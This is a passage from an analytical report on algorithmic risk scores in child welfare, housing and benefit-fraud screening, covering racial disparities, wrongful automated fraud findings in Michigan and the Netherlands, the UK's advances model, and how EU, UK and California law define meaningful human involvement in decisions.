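
Reducing racial bias was a major reason the county adopted the tool, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), which summarizes a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and others. The study compared the decisions staff made using the tool with those the score alone would have produced.

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis. The variable they had used to identify children contained errors, and the county recommended another way to exclude families with open cases. The researchers repeated their calculations on the county's preferred data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give both sets of results:

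| | Original data | County's preferred data |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Score alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff with score: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Racial gap, score alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, staff with score | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
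| Accuracy, staff with score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

In both versions, the gap was less than half as large when staff decided. The accuracy result reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether staff or the score is more accurate. They also question the measure of accuracy, because an investigation can affect whether a child is later removed and because staff are not trying to predict the same outcome as the tool.

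The gap under the score alone depends on the cut-off. The percentages in the table match a rule that investigates every child in the high band or above, which is 58% of all children in the county's preferred data. If the rule had covered only the mandatory range, it would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. The gap would have narrowed to 11.7 points, but Black children would have been 1.56 times as likely as white children to be investigated. The ratio is 1.36 under the broader rule and was 1.16 when staff decided.

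Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the score to decide alone. They think the right comparison is with earlier practice. But the theoretical comparison is still useful to an agency thinking of giving the score more authority, as the county was in 2019.

### Compared with decisions before the tool

Stapleton and colleagues' figures show little change from earlier practice. On the county's preferred data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points after. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger improvement in 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. They counted reports instead of children and compared changes over time in reports involving Black and white children.

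The gap in investigation rates fell by 3.3 points from 10.9. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, it fell by 6 points, or 65%. The overall gap narrowed sharply in the tool's first year and then widened again, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the high-risk default played an important part.

A default can narrow a gap even if it affects both groups in the same way. Suppose staff investigate 65% of high-scoring Black families and 56% of high-scoring white families. If the default reverses a third of the dismissals in each group, the rates rise to 77% and 71%, and the gap shrinks by a third, from 9 points to 6. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that dismissals in the top range did fall by about a third. A 65% reduction in the gap would therefore mean that dismissals fell proportionally more for white families.

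Narrowing the gap this way means investigating more people. Among the highest scores, Rittenhouse and colleagues found more investigations that did not lead to a child's removal within six months. They also found fewer dismissed reports that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months. Across all scores, such cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. Whether families were better off depends on how much the additional investigations helped or harmed them, which these records do not measure.

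Critics had raised a similar point about the county's first commissioned evaluation. In it, Stanford University researchers found that the tool reduced the racial gap in cases opened for services, mainly because the county opened more cases on white children. The advocacy group NCCPR (2019) objected that the county was presenting greater intervention in white families' lives as progress on race. The researchers treated the additional children as needing help.

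The second Stanford evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the racial gap shrank by 32% for investigations and 92% for cases opened, and disappeared for removals. Only the result for cases opened was statistically significant, and the later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

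In its summary, the county reports "striking alignment" among this evaluation, an earlier version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' study and the randomised trial in Colorado. It describes the Rittenhouse study as independent, but two of the study's three authors built the tool and still work with the county on other projects, as they disclose in the paper. The study's results are consistent with the more modest changes that De-Arteaga and colleagues found, but researchers with no stake in the tool need to confirm the estimated size of the improvement.

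### The dispute over cut-offs and score bands

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised how the tool's designers had chosen its cut-offs and score bands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, the ACLU found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and gave higher risk scores to households with disabled residents.

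According to the county's documents, a score of 18 means that a child ranks in the top 15% of past reports, which is different from a fixed probability of harm. The designers could have set the bands by probability instead. They also chose to use the highest score in the household, when they could have scored only the alleged victim. Both choices affect which families face an investigation by default, and neither follows from the model's accuracy.

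Allegheny County has defended the tool by comparing it with decisions made without one. In NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, DHS director Erin Dalton argues that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The department says it left race out of the model because including it did not improve accuracy, but acknowledges that other data, such as criminal history, may carry institutional bias into the score.

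The two sides are partly answering different questions. A tool can give Black families higher scores than white families and still reduce the racial gap in investigations, if staff previously treated Black and white families with similar scores differently. A smaller gap would not show that the county had chosen the fairest available threshold.

### A second assessment for housing

In 2020 the county introduced another score, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, for people seeking help with homelessness. It uses county records to estimate the chance of three events in the next year: a jail stay, a hospital stay for a behavioural health problem, and four or more emergency room visits. Scores range from 1 to 10, and here a high score helps the person because it gives them priority for supportive housing.

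Staff must add a questionnaire in some cases, such as when the county's records on someone are too new or when the person is fleeing domestic violence. They sometimes use it in other cases, and must always record a reason. The higher of the two scores counts, so the questionnaire can raise someone's priority but never lower it. If the two scores were unrelated and every score were equally likely, a person with both would have a 36% chance of getting a 9 or 10, compared with 20% for a person with only one.

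Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, found that white clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to get the questionnaire, largely because the county had poorer data on white clients. Among clients who took it, white clients were also much more likely than Black clients to enter a housing programme, partly because of differences in veteran status, chronic homelessness and other factors that affect eligibility.

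There was no evidence of a racial gap among people whom staff assessed from records alone. But the overall gap in access to housing programmes did not shrink after the county replaced its interview-based test, which had tended to give white clients higher scores. Although the rule on missing data applied to everyone, white clients more often got a second chance at a high score because of it.

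## Case reports from fraud and claims screening

Allegheny County's staff could always override the score, but some agencies, banks and insurers have let software accuse people of fraud or stop payments on its own. Outsiders learn about these systems mostly from lawsuits, regulators, auditors and journalists. These sources can show in detail how a system failed and how many people it wrongly accused, but not how typical such failures are, because few people investigate a system that seems to work.

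### Why most flagged people are honest

Fraud is much rarer than good job performance, which changes what a flag means. Suppose 1% of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a score flags 90% of the fraudulent claims but only 5% of the honest ones:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |

About 85% of the flagged claimants are honest. A stricter threshold that flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the honest ones would still flag more honest claimants (990) than fraudulent ones (600).

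Human review helps but leaves many mistakes. The reviewers in the earlier insurance example, who missed 20% of frauds and blocked 10% of honest claims, would block 720 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones here, so about two in five of the claims they blocked would be honest.

The other 4,455 honest claimants eventually get their money, but if the agency withholds payment during the review, they may miss their rent while they wait. A job applicant is better off in the review band than rejected by the software, but for someone who depends on a weekly payment, the review can itself cause harm.

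### Michigan: fraud findings issued at night

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) around 2013. MiDAS used if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees, instead of a score. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from a lawsuit against the agency's contractors, describes how a case could go from a flag to a wage deduction without any staff:

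1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's benefits and the wages an employer had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply came, it found that the claimant had committed fraud on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from people who said they had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
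5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Fraud legally requires intent, which MiDAS could not judge, and the system counted an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Many people had no reason to look for a questionnaire, since the agency could send one long after they had stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo last collected benefits in June 2013. A questionnaire appeared in Cahoo's online account in May 2014, and a year later the agency demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but the questionnaire did not warn claimants that failing to answer would count as fraud.

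A consulting firm had instead advised the agency to have MiDAS only recommend a decision, which an examiner would then review. A manager would have to approve any departure from the recommendation. This is the mandatory design with an override, much like Allegheny County's. The firm also recommended some of the practices that went wrong, including a way of estimating wages that later caused thousands of reversals.

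The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
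| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

These figures exclude 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases (FOX 17, 2016). If the 40,195 cases include that batch, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

### What the gap between 85% and 44% means

The 41-point gap mixes the effect of human judgement with the effect of hearing from the accused. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Claimants who answer the agency may differ from those who never saw the questionnaire, and their answers give the investigator something to work with. The direction of the gap is plausible as an effect of involving a person,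 but its size is not a reliable measure of that effect, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random.

It is also unclear which category some cases belong in. In early 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but its final count was 22,589. In the contractors' lawsuit, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log marked those findings "batch", the label for automatic steps, and showed several steps completed within seconds, late in the evening. If other automatic findings were counted in the second row of the table, the real gap is wider.

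The 44% matters as much as the 85%, because an investigator had handled these cases and the agency still could not support almost half of the findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 of these cases, or 47.5%, and that 72% of those reversals were needed because it had averaged wages over a whole quarter.

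Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging assigns $500 of wages to every week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Without the reversals it caused, the rate would have been about 13%.

Most of the errors the investigators missed came from a rule the agency had adopted. The court notes that staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the software. A reviewer who applies the same rule to the same wage records will repeat the mistake, even if they work carefully.

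A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The wage cases often could not be settled either way, because many employers did not supply weekly figures, and the agency reversed its finding when they were missing. The 85% is therefore the share of fraud findings that the agency could not support, and it includes claimants who had made mistakes. Someone who had only filled in a form wrongly could still face a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

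WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reports that an agency spokesman blamed employers for sending inaccurate information and said "there's nothing wrong with the system", while federal officials were pressing for the cases to be reopened. Employers' errors explain some of the discrepancies, but not why a discrepancy plus an unanswered form counted as deliberate fraud.

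The agency had little financial reason to look for its own mistakes. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The cost calculation described earlier treats a wrong accusation as a cost to the organisation, but here it could bring in revenue, at least until someone challenged it.

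The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's mistakes took years to correct. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but a court did not approve a further $20 million settlement until January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The settlement covers about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), whereas the agency's review had involved the cases of 49,910 people.

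### When the review stops the money

Michigan now forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. But a person waiting for a human decision can be in much the same position as someone a computer has rejected. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained in its response to a state audit that MiDAS could stop payment on ordinary claims when the agency received conflicting information about an important fact.

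The queue grew during the COVID-19 pandemic. The auditors found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, or roughly 640,000 cases, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many were probably real fraud, since pandemic benefits attracted identity thieves, and the figure doesn't show how many honest people were waiting. Honest claimants whose reviews never finished were effectively rejected, but they had no decision to appeal.

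Banks have caused similar harm by freezing accounts. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The same year, the regulator fined Bank of America over a fraud filter that automatically froze prepaid cards carrying unemployment benefits. At the same false alarm rate, freezing accounts does far more damage than blocking single card payments, as Stripe does in the earlier example, because a frozen account stops an honest customer from using it to pay for anything, including rent and food.

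### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. In principle, this design is safer than Michigan's, because a high score led to a human review rather than directly to a finding. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing official was not told why the model had rated the application high-risk.

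An official in that position knows that something is supposedly wrong but not what, and cannot check the reason for the suspicion, so the natural step is to ask the family for more evidence. When parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the authority often did not answer.

The Dutch data protection authority's statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, describes three violations. The tax authority kept records of people's second nationality that it no longer needed, used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud, and used "Dutch/not Dutch" as an indicator in the system that automatically marked applications as risky. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), the regulator called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper".

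The figure most often cited for the case, 1.4 million people, relates to the first violation and counts those whose dual nationality was still on file in May 2018. Most of them may never have had a risk score. Amnesty International puts the number of parents and caregivers falsely accused of fraud in the tens of thousands. Accusations could come from the search for organised fraud as well as from the model, and neither figure measures how many families the score selected.

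A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part in the scandal that brought down the government in 2021. According to Pinsent Masons, the tax authority told the regulator that it had stopped using nationality data in the risk model and had deleted the records of dual nationality by mid-2020. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

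### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more than most agencies about how its fraud model treats different groups. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if they can't cover their bills before the first payment. A machine learning model estimates the chance that a request is fraudulent. The department pays low-risk requests automatically unless another fraud control stops them, and an employee decides the high-risk ones. This is automatic acceptance without automatic rejection.

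DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes an unusual precaution against automation bias. The reviewing employee does not see the risk score or know that the model referred the case. The queue also includes a random sample of requests that the model rated as low-risk, so being in the queue is weaker evidence of fraud. Dutch officials also did not know the reasons for a high score, but they knew that the system had flagged the applicant.

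The random sample also eases the selective labels problem, because it lets the department estimate how much fraud the model misses.

The department compared groups on two measures for the year to March 2025. One is how often the model referred a group's requests. The other is how often staff refused the requests it referred, which the department treats as the share of correct referrals. A value of 1 means equal to the comparison group:

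| Group | Comparison group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
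| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The 49.24 figure is startling but is based on very few people, because claimants aged 66 or over made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for those aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44 and was right about them much less often. The department accepts that the model is not working as well as expected for older claimants and has promised to retrain it.

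The department considers the results for couples and people with an illness good because both measures point the same way. That test is too weak, because a group can pass it and still face more checks that find nothing. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants, and staff refuse 40 of them. The published ratios then imply that the model refers 83 of every 10,000 requests from couples, and staff refuse about 8. Staff would approve about 75 of the couples' referred requests and 60 of the single claimants', so couples would face more checks that found nothing, despite fewer checks overall. The department withholds the real rates, and couples would face fewer such checks than single claimants if staff refuse less than about a fifth of single claimants' referred requests.

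The nationality result illustrates the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Referrals of UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to end in refusal, so the model was fair by that measure. But non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to face a check, including checks that ended in approval. The refusal measure also depends on the accuracy of staff decisions, because a request counts as fraudulent if an employee refused it. According to a separate public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was trained on earlier outcomes, so past mistakes by staff could have shaped its scores.

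Unlike the Dutch model, this one apparently does not use nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry after the department showed it confidential evidence that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that European citizens with protected rights faced no greater risk of disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile with a referral ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals as a whole, unless only the final refusal counts as a disadvantage. Other facts about a claim can differ between nationalities and produce the gap even if the model does not use nationality.

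There are no results for ethnicity or sex because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that the department "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

The department's defence rests mainly on the human decision and the short delay. It typically paid approved requests a day after they were made if the model had referred them, and on the same day if no fraud control had stopped them. That is a far lighter burden than Michigan's. However, the one-day figure is a median, so it gives little information about the longest waits. It also excludes honest people whom staff refused, although they could apply again.

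The department also reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random selection. Because fraud is rare, many of the model's referrals can still be false alarms. If 10% of all requests were fraudulent, 29% of the model's referrals would be for fraudulent requests and the other 71% would be for honest ones.

The model's direct savings are small. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million. He credited the department's wider set of controls with preventing much more fraud. The department paid 1.4 million advances in one year, so refusals that began with the model affect a tiny share of claimants. The department has not published how many honest people the model flagged for checks.

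The department is now testing another model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff again making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This can be true even if a model chooses whose payment waits for a check. The reply gave no figures for any group.

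### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model was meant to select welfare applications for staff to investigate further. The city tried to remove bias from the model before using it on real applicants. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported that the first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. After the developers reweighted the training examples, the gap nearly disappeared in tests on past data.

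When Amsterdam piloted the model on new applications in 2023, the bias came back in a different form. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others, and the city abandoned it. Retraining is also the UK department's remedy for its age and nationality gaps, so Amsterdam's experience is a reason to test the retrained model on new claims before concluding that the gaps are fixed.

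### Insurance doctors and the one-second review

Health insurers in the US have faced a different accusation, that their human review is only a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna compared claims with a list of tests the company would cover for each diagnosis, and that doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

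Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. Patients can still have to pay the bill, however. Some of them sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. If the reported timing is right, no doctor could have opened the patients' files, and the signatures resemble the "rubber-stamped" job rejections that the ICO regards as solely automated.

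Patients suing another insurer, Humana, allege that it disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the output of nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They also allege that Humana refuses when patients ask to see the algorithm's reports. The court summarises these allegations in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) but does not rule on whether they are true.

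The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if accurate, that figure covers only the denials that patients contested, which are probably the least justified ones. Michigan's review is more informative because the agency re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed.

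## When the law counts a human as having decided

European data protection law gives people more rights over decisions made by software alone than over decisions in which a human took part. An organisation makes both kinds of decision if it lets software decide cases with very high or very low scores and has people review the rest, so the rights of the people it scores depend on what the law counts as human involvement.

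The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

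*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

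Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the board of EU data protection authorities reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt explains in a review for Jotwell. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2023. This matters because people who are automatically rejected rarely know that no human looked at their case.

Employers are most likely to need the contract exception. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out irrelevant ones. Otherwise, the guidelines define "necessary" narrowly, and the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work. A review band makes the exception harder for an employer to justify, because recruiters who read some of the applications could in principle read the rest, so the employer has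 to argue that there are too many to read.

### One hiring process, five complications

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identify five difficulties with applying Article 22 to multi-stage processes and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

An employer receives 2,000 applications, and a vendor's software scores them. Recruiters spend ten minutes on each of the 1,200 that score 0.4 or more, and invite 100 of these applicants to interview. The other 800 applicants get a rejection email overnight. The recruiters have read 60% of the applications and personally chosen everyone who gets an interview, but no human has read those of 800 of the 1,900 people rejected.

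A process can include adequate human review overall even though some people in it receive none. Article 22 gives the right to each individual, so the natural approach is to ask whether a human was adequately involved in each applicant's decision. On that approach, the 800 applicants whom no recruiter reviewed faced a solely automated decision, regardless of the 200 hours recruiters spent on everyone else. A regulator that asked only whether the process includes proper review might be satisfied by those 200 hours.

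It is also unclear which step counts as the decision. It could be when the software calculated a score of 0.35, when the email was sent, or when a manager, months earlier, set the cut-off at 0.4. If it was the manager's choice, a human decided all 800 cases before any of those people had applied. Article 22 would then apply to very little, since someone always chooses the threshold or buys the software that sets it. Still, the UK regulator takes a fairly similar view of knockout questions, which is that applying a fixed yes-or-no rule is not a decision about the candidate.

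It is also unclear whether potential effects on applicants count as significant, or only actual ones. All 2,000 applicants entered a process that could reject them automatically, but it automatically rejected only 800. If potential effects count, the employer needs a valid exception for everyone from the start. If only actual effects count, it needs one for the 800, but it can't identify them until the software has scored them, and by then it is too late to ask for their consent.

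Automation early in a process can also rule out an outcome before a human reviews anyone. The recruiters can choose freely, but only among the 1,200 applicants left after the automated rejections. Having a director approve the final list of 100 would add another human to the process but still give the 800 rejected applicants no chance of an interview.

The remaining problem affects the 1,200 people who do get a review. Recruiters may see their applications in order of score, with coloured labels, and run out of interview slots halfway down. If only the final step counts in law, the choice still seems entirely human. Jotwell's reviewer thinks this may be the most significant of the five problems, because earlier automated steps shape the options of the person who makes the final choice.

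Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could turn all this into clear, fair and consistent rules. Courts have since settled part of it.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down a loan applicant based on information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency to explain. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

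The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant's protection would have a gap, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to, since it hadn't made the decision.

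The facts resemble a rejection threshold. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low almost always led to a refusal. The court did not need to find that a high score guaranteed a loan, so a score can come under Article 22 even if it determines the outcome only for people with low scores.

In the hiring example, the vendor may be making Article 22 decisions about the 800 rejected applicants, although the employer chose the cut-off. The vendor would then need an exception of its own, and it has no contract with the applicants and isn't planning one. (Whether it is also liable for discrimination is a separate matter.)

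For the 1,200, whether the law counts a human as having decided depends on how far the recruiters rely on the score, and the Court gave no percentage. Recruiters who went against the score as often as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would hardly be drawing strongly on it. A recruiter who goes down the list from the top until the slots are full comes much closer to doing so. The vendor may not know how its client's recruiters use the score, even though its legal position can depend on it.

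### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers did

Some national authorities and courts had already found that human involvement does not always take a decision outside Article 22. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) reviewed cases under the article and concluded that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

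Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that specialists in its risk team had investigated, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court asked what the specialists had contributed. Uber had not shown their qualifications or knowledge, and the drivers had had no chance to put their case to the specialists. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review in such a case therefore needs evidence of that review beyond the existence of a review team.

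The court ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions about allocating work. A driver with a bad score may get less work without ever receiving anything that looks like a rejection.

The court in SCHUFA considered how much the outcome depends on the score, while the court in Uber considered what the reviewer did. If a careful reviewer investigates every case, hears from the person, and agrees with the score 98% of the time because the score is usually right, the reviewer's work is plainly more than symbolic. It is harder to say whether the organisation is "drawing strongly" on the score, since the records would look the same if the reviewer had deferred to it.

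### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have allowed the contract exception to apply even where a human could have made the decision.

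The EU's member states, who negotiate through the Council, accepted only part of this. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that keeps the prohibition and moves the change to the contract exception into a recital, a part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has a similar recital. Under that recital, an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision merely because a human could take it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive.

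That small change would matter a lot to employers with a review band. The fact that recruiters read 1,200 applications would no longer count against automating the other 800. The recital also compares automated methods only with each other, so the employer would not have to show that human review was worse.

None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). In December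 2026 the Swedish business federation reported that a split in the largest political group, the EPP, had paused Parliament's negotiations (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*).

### The UK, the AI Act and California

The UK has gone further than the EU Council wants to. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, though restrictions like the old ones still apply to sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Whether a decision counts as automated in the UK therefore now mostly affects whether someone gets these safeguards, rather than whether an automatic rejection is allowed.

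The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes most scores of the kind discussed here. Under the ICO's guidance, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the software's recommendation, and must weigh it alongside other information. The ICO therefore did not count the manager who only glanced at red-labelled candidates as having made a decision.

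The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

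The AI Act does not generally require a human to look at each case. Two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but recruitment has no such rule. The employer in the example could have well-trained staff who monitor the software and can switch it off, and still reject 800 people whose applications nobody had read. Their protection would have to come from Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud filter is not high-risk on that ground.

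The deadline for these duties has also moved, from August 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026) to 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and other stand-alone high-risk systems. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council agreed in May on the new timetable for high-risk systems, including those used in employment. Parliament adopted its position at first reading on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

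California's privacy regulator has written the most explicit test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to give notice, explain decisions on request and in some cases offer an opt-out, which is not required for some hiring tools or when the business offers an appeal to a human. The rules do not cover public agencies.

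| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as EU regulators read it | Can change the decision | Required | All relevant data | No minimum |
| UK law and ICO guidance | Can go against the recommendation | Required | Score weighed with other factors | No minimum, but a glance is too little |
| EU AI Act | Can disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training, including on automation bias | Enough to interpret the output | No minimum, but "necessary support" |
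| California | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | No minimum |

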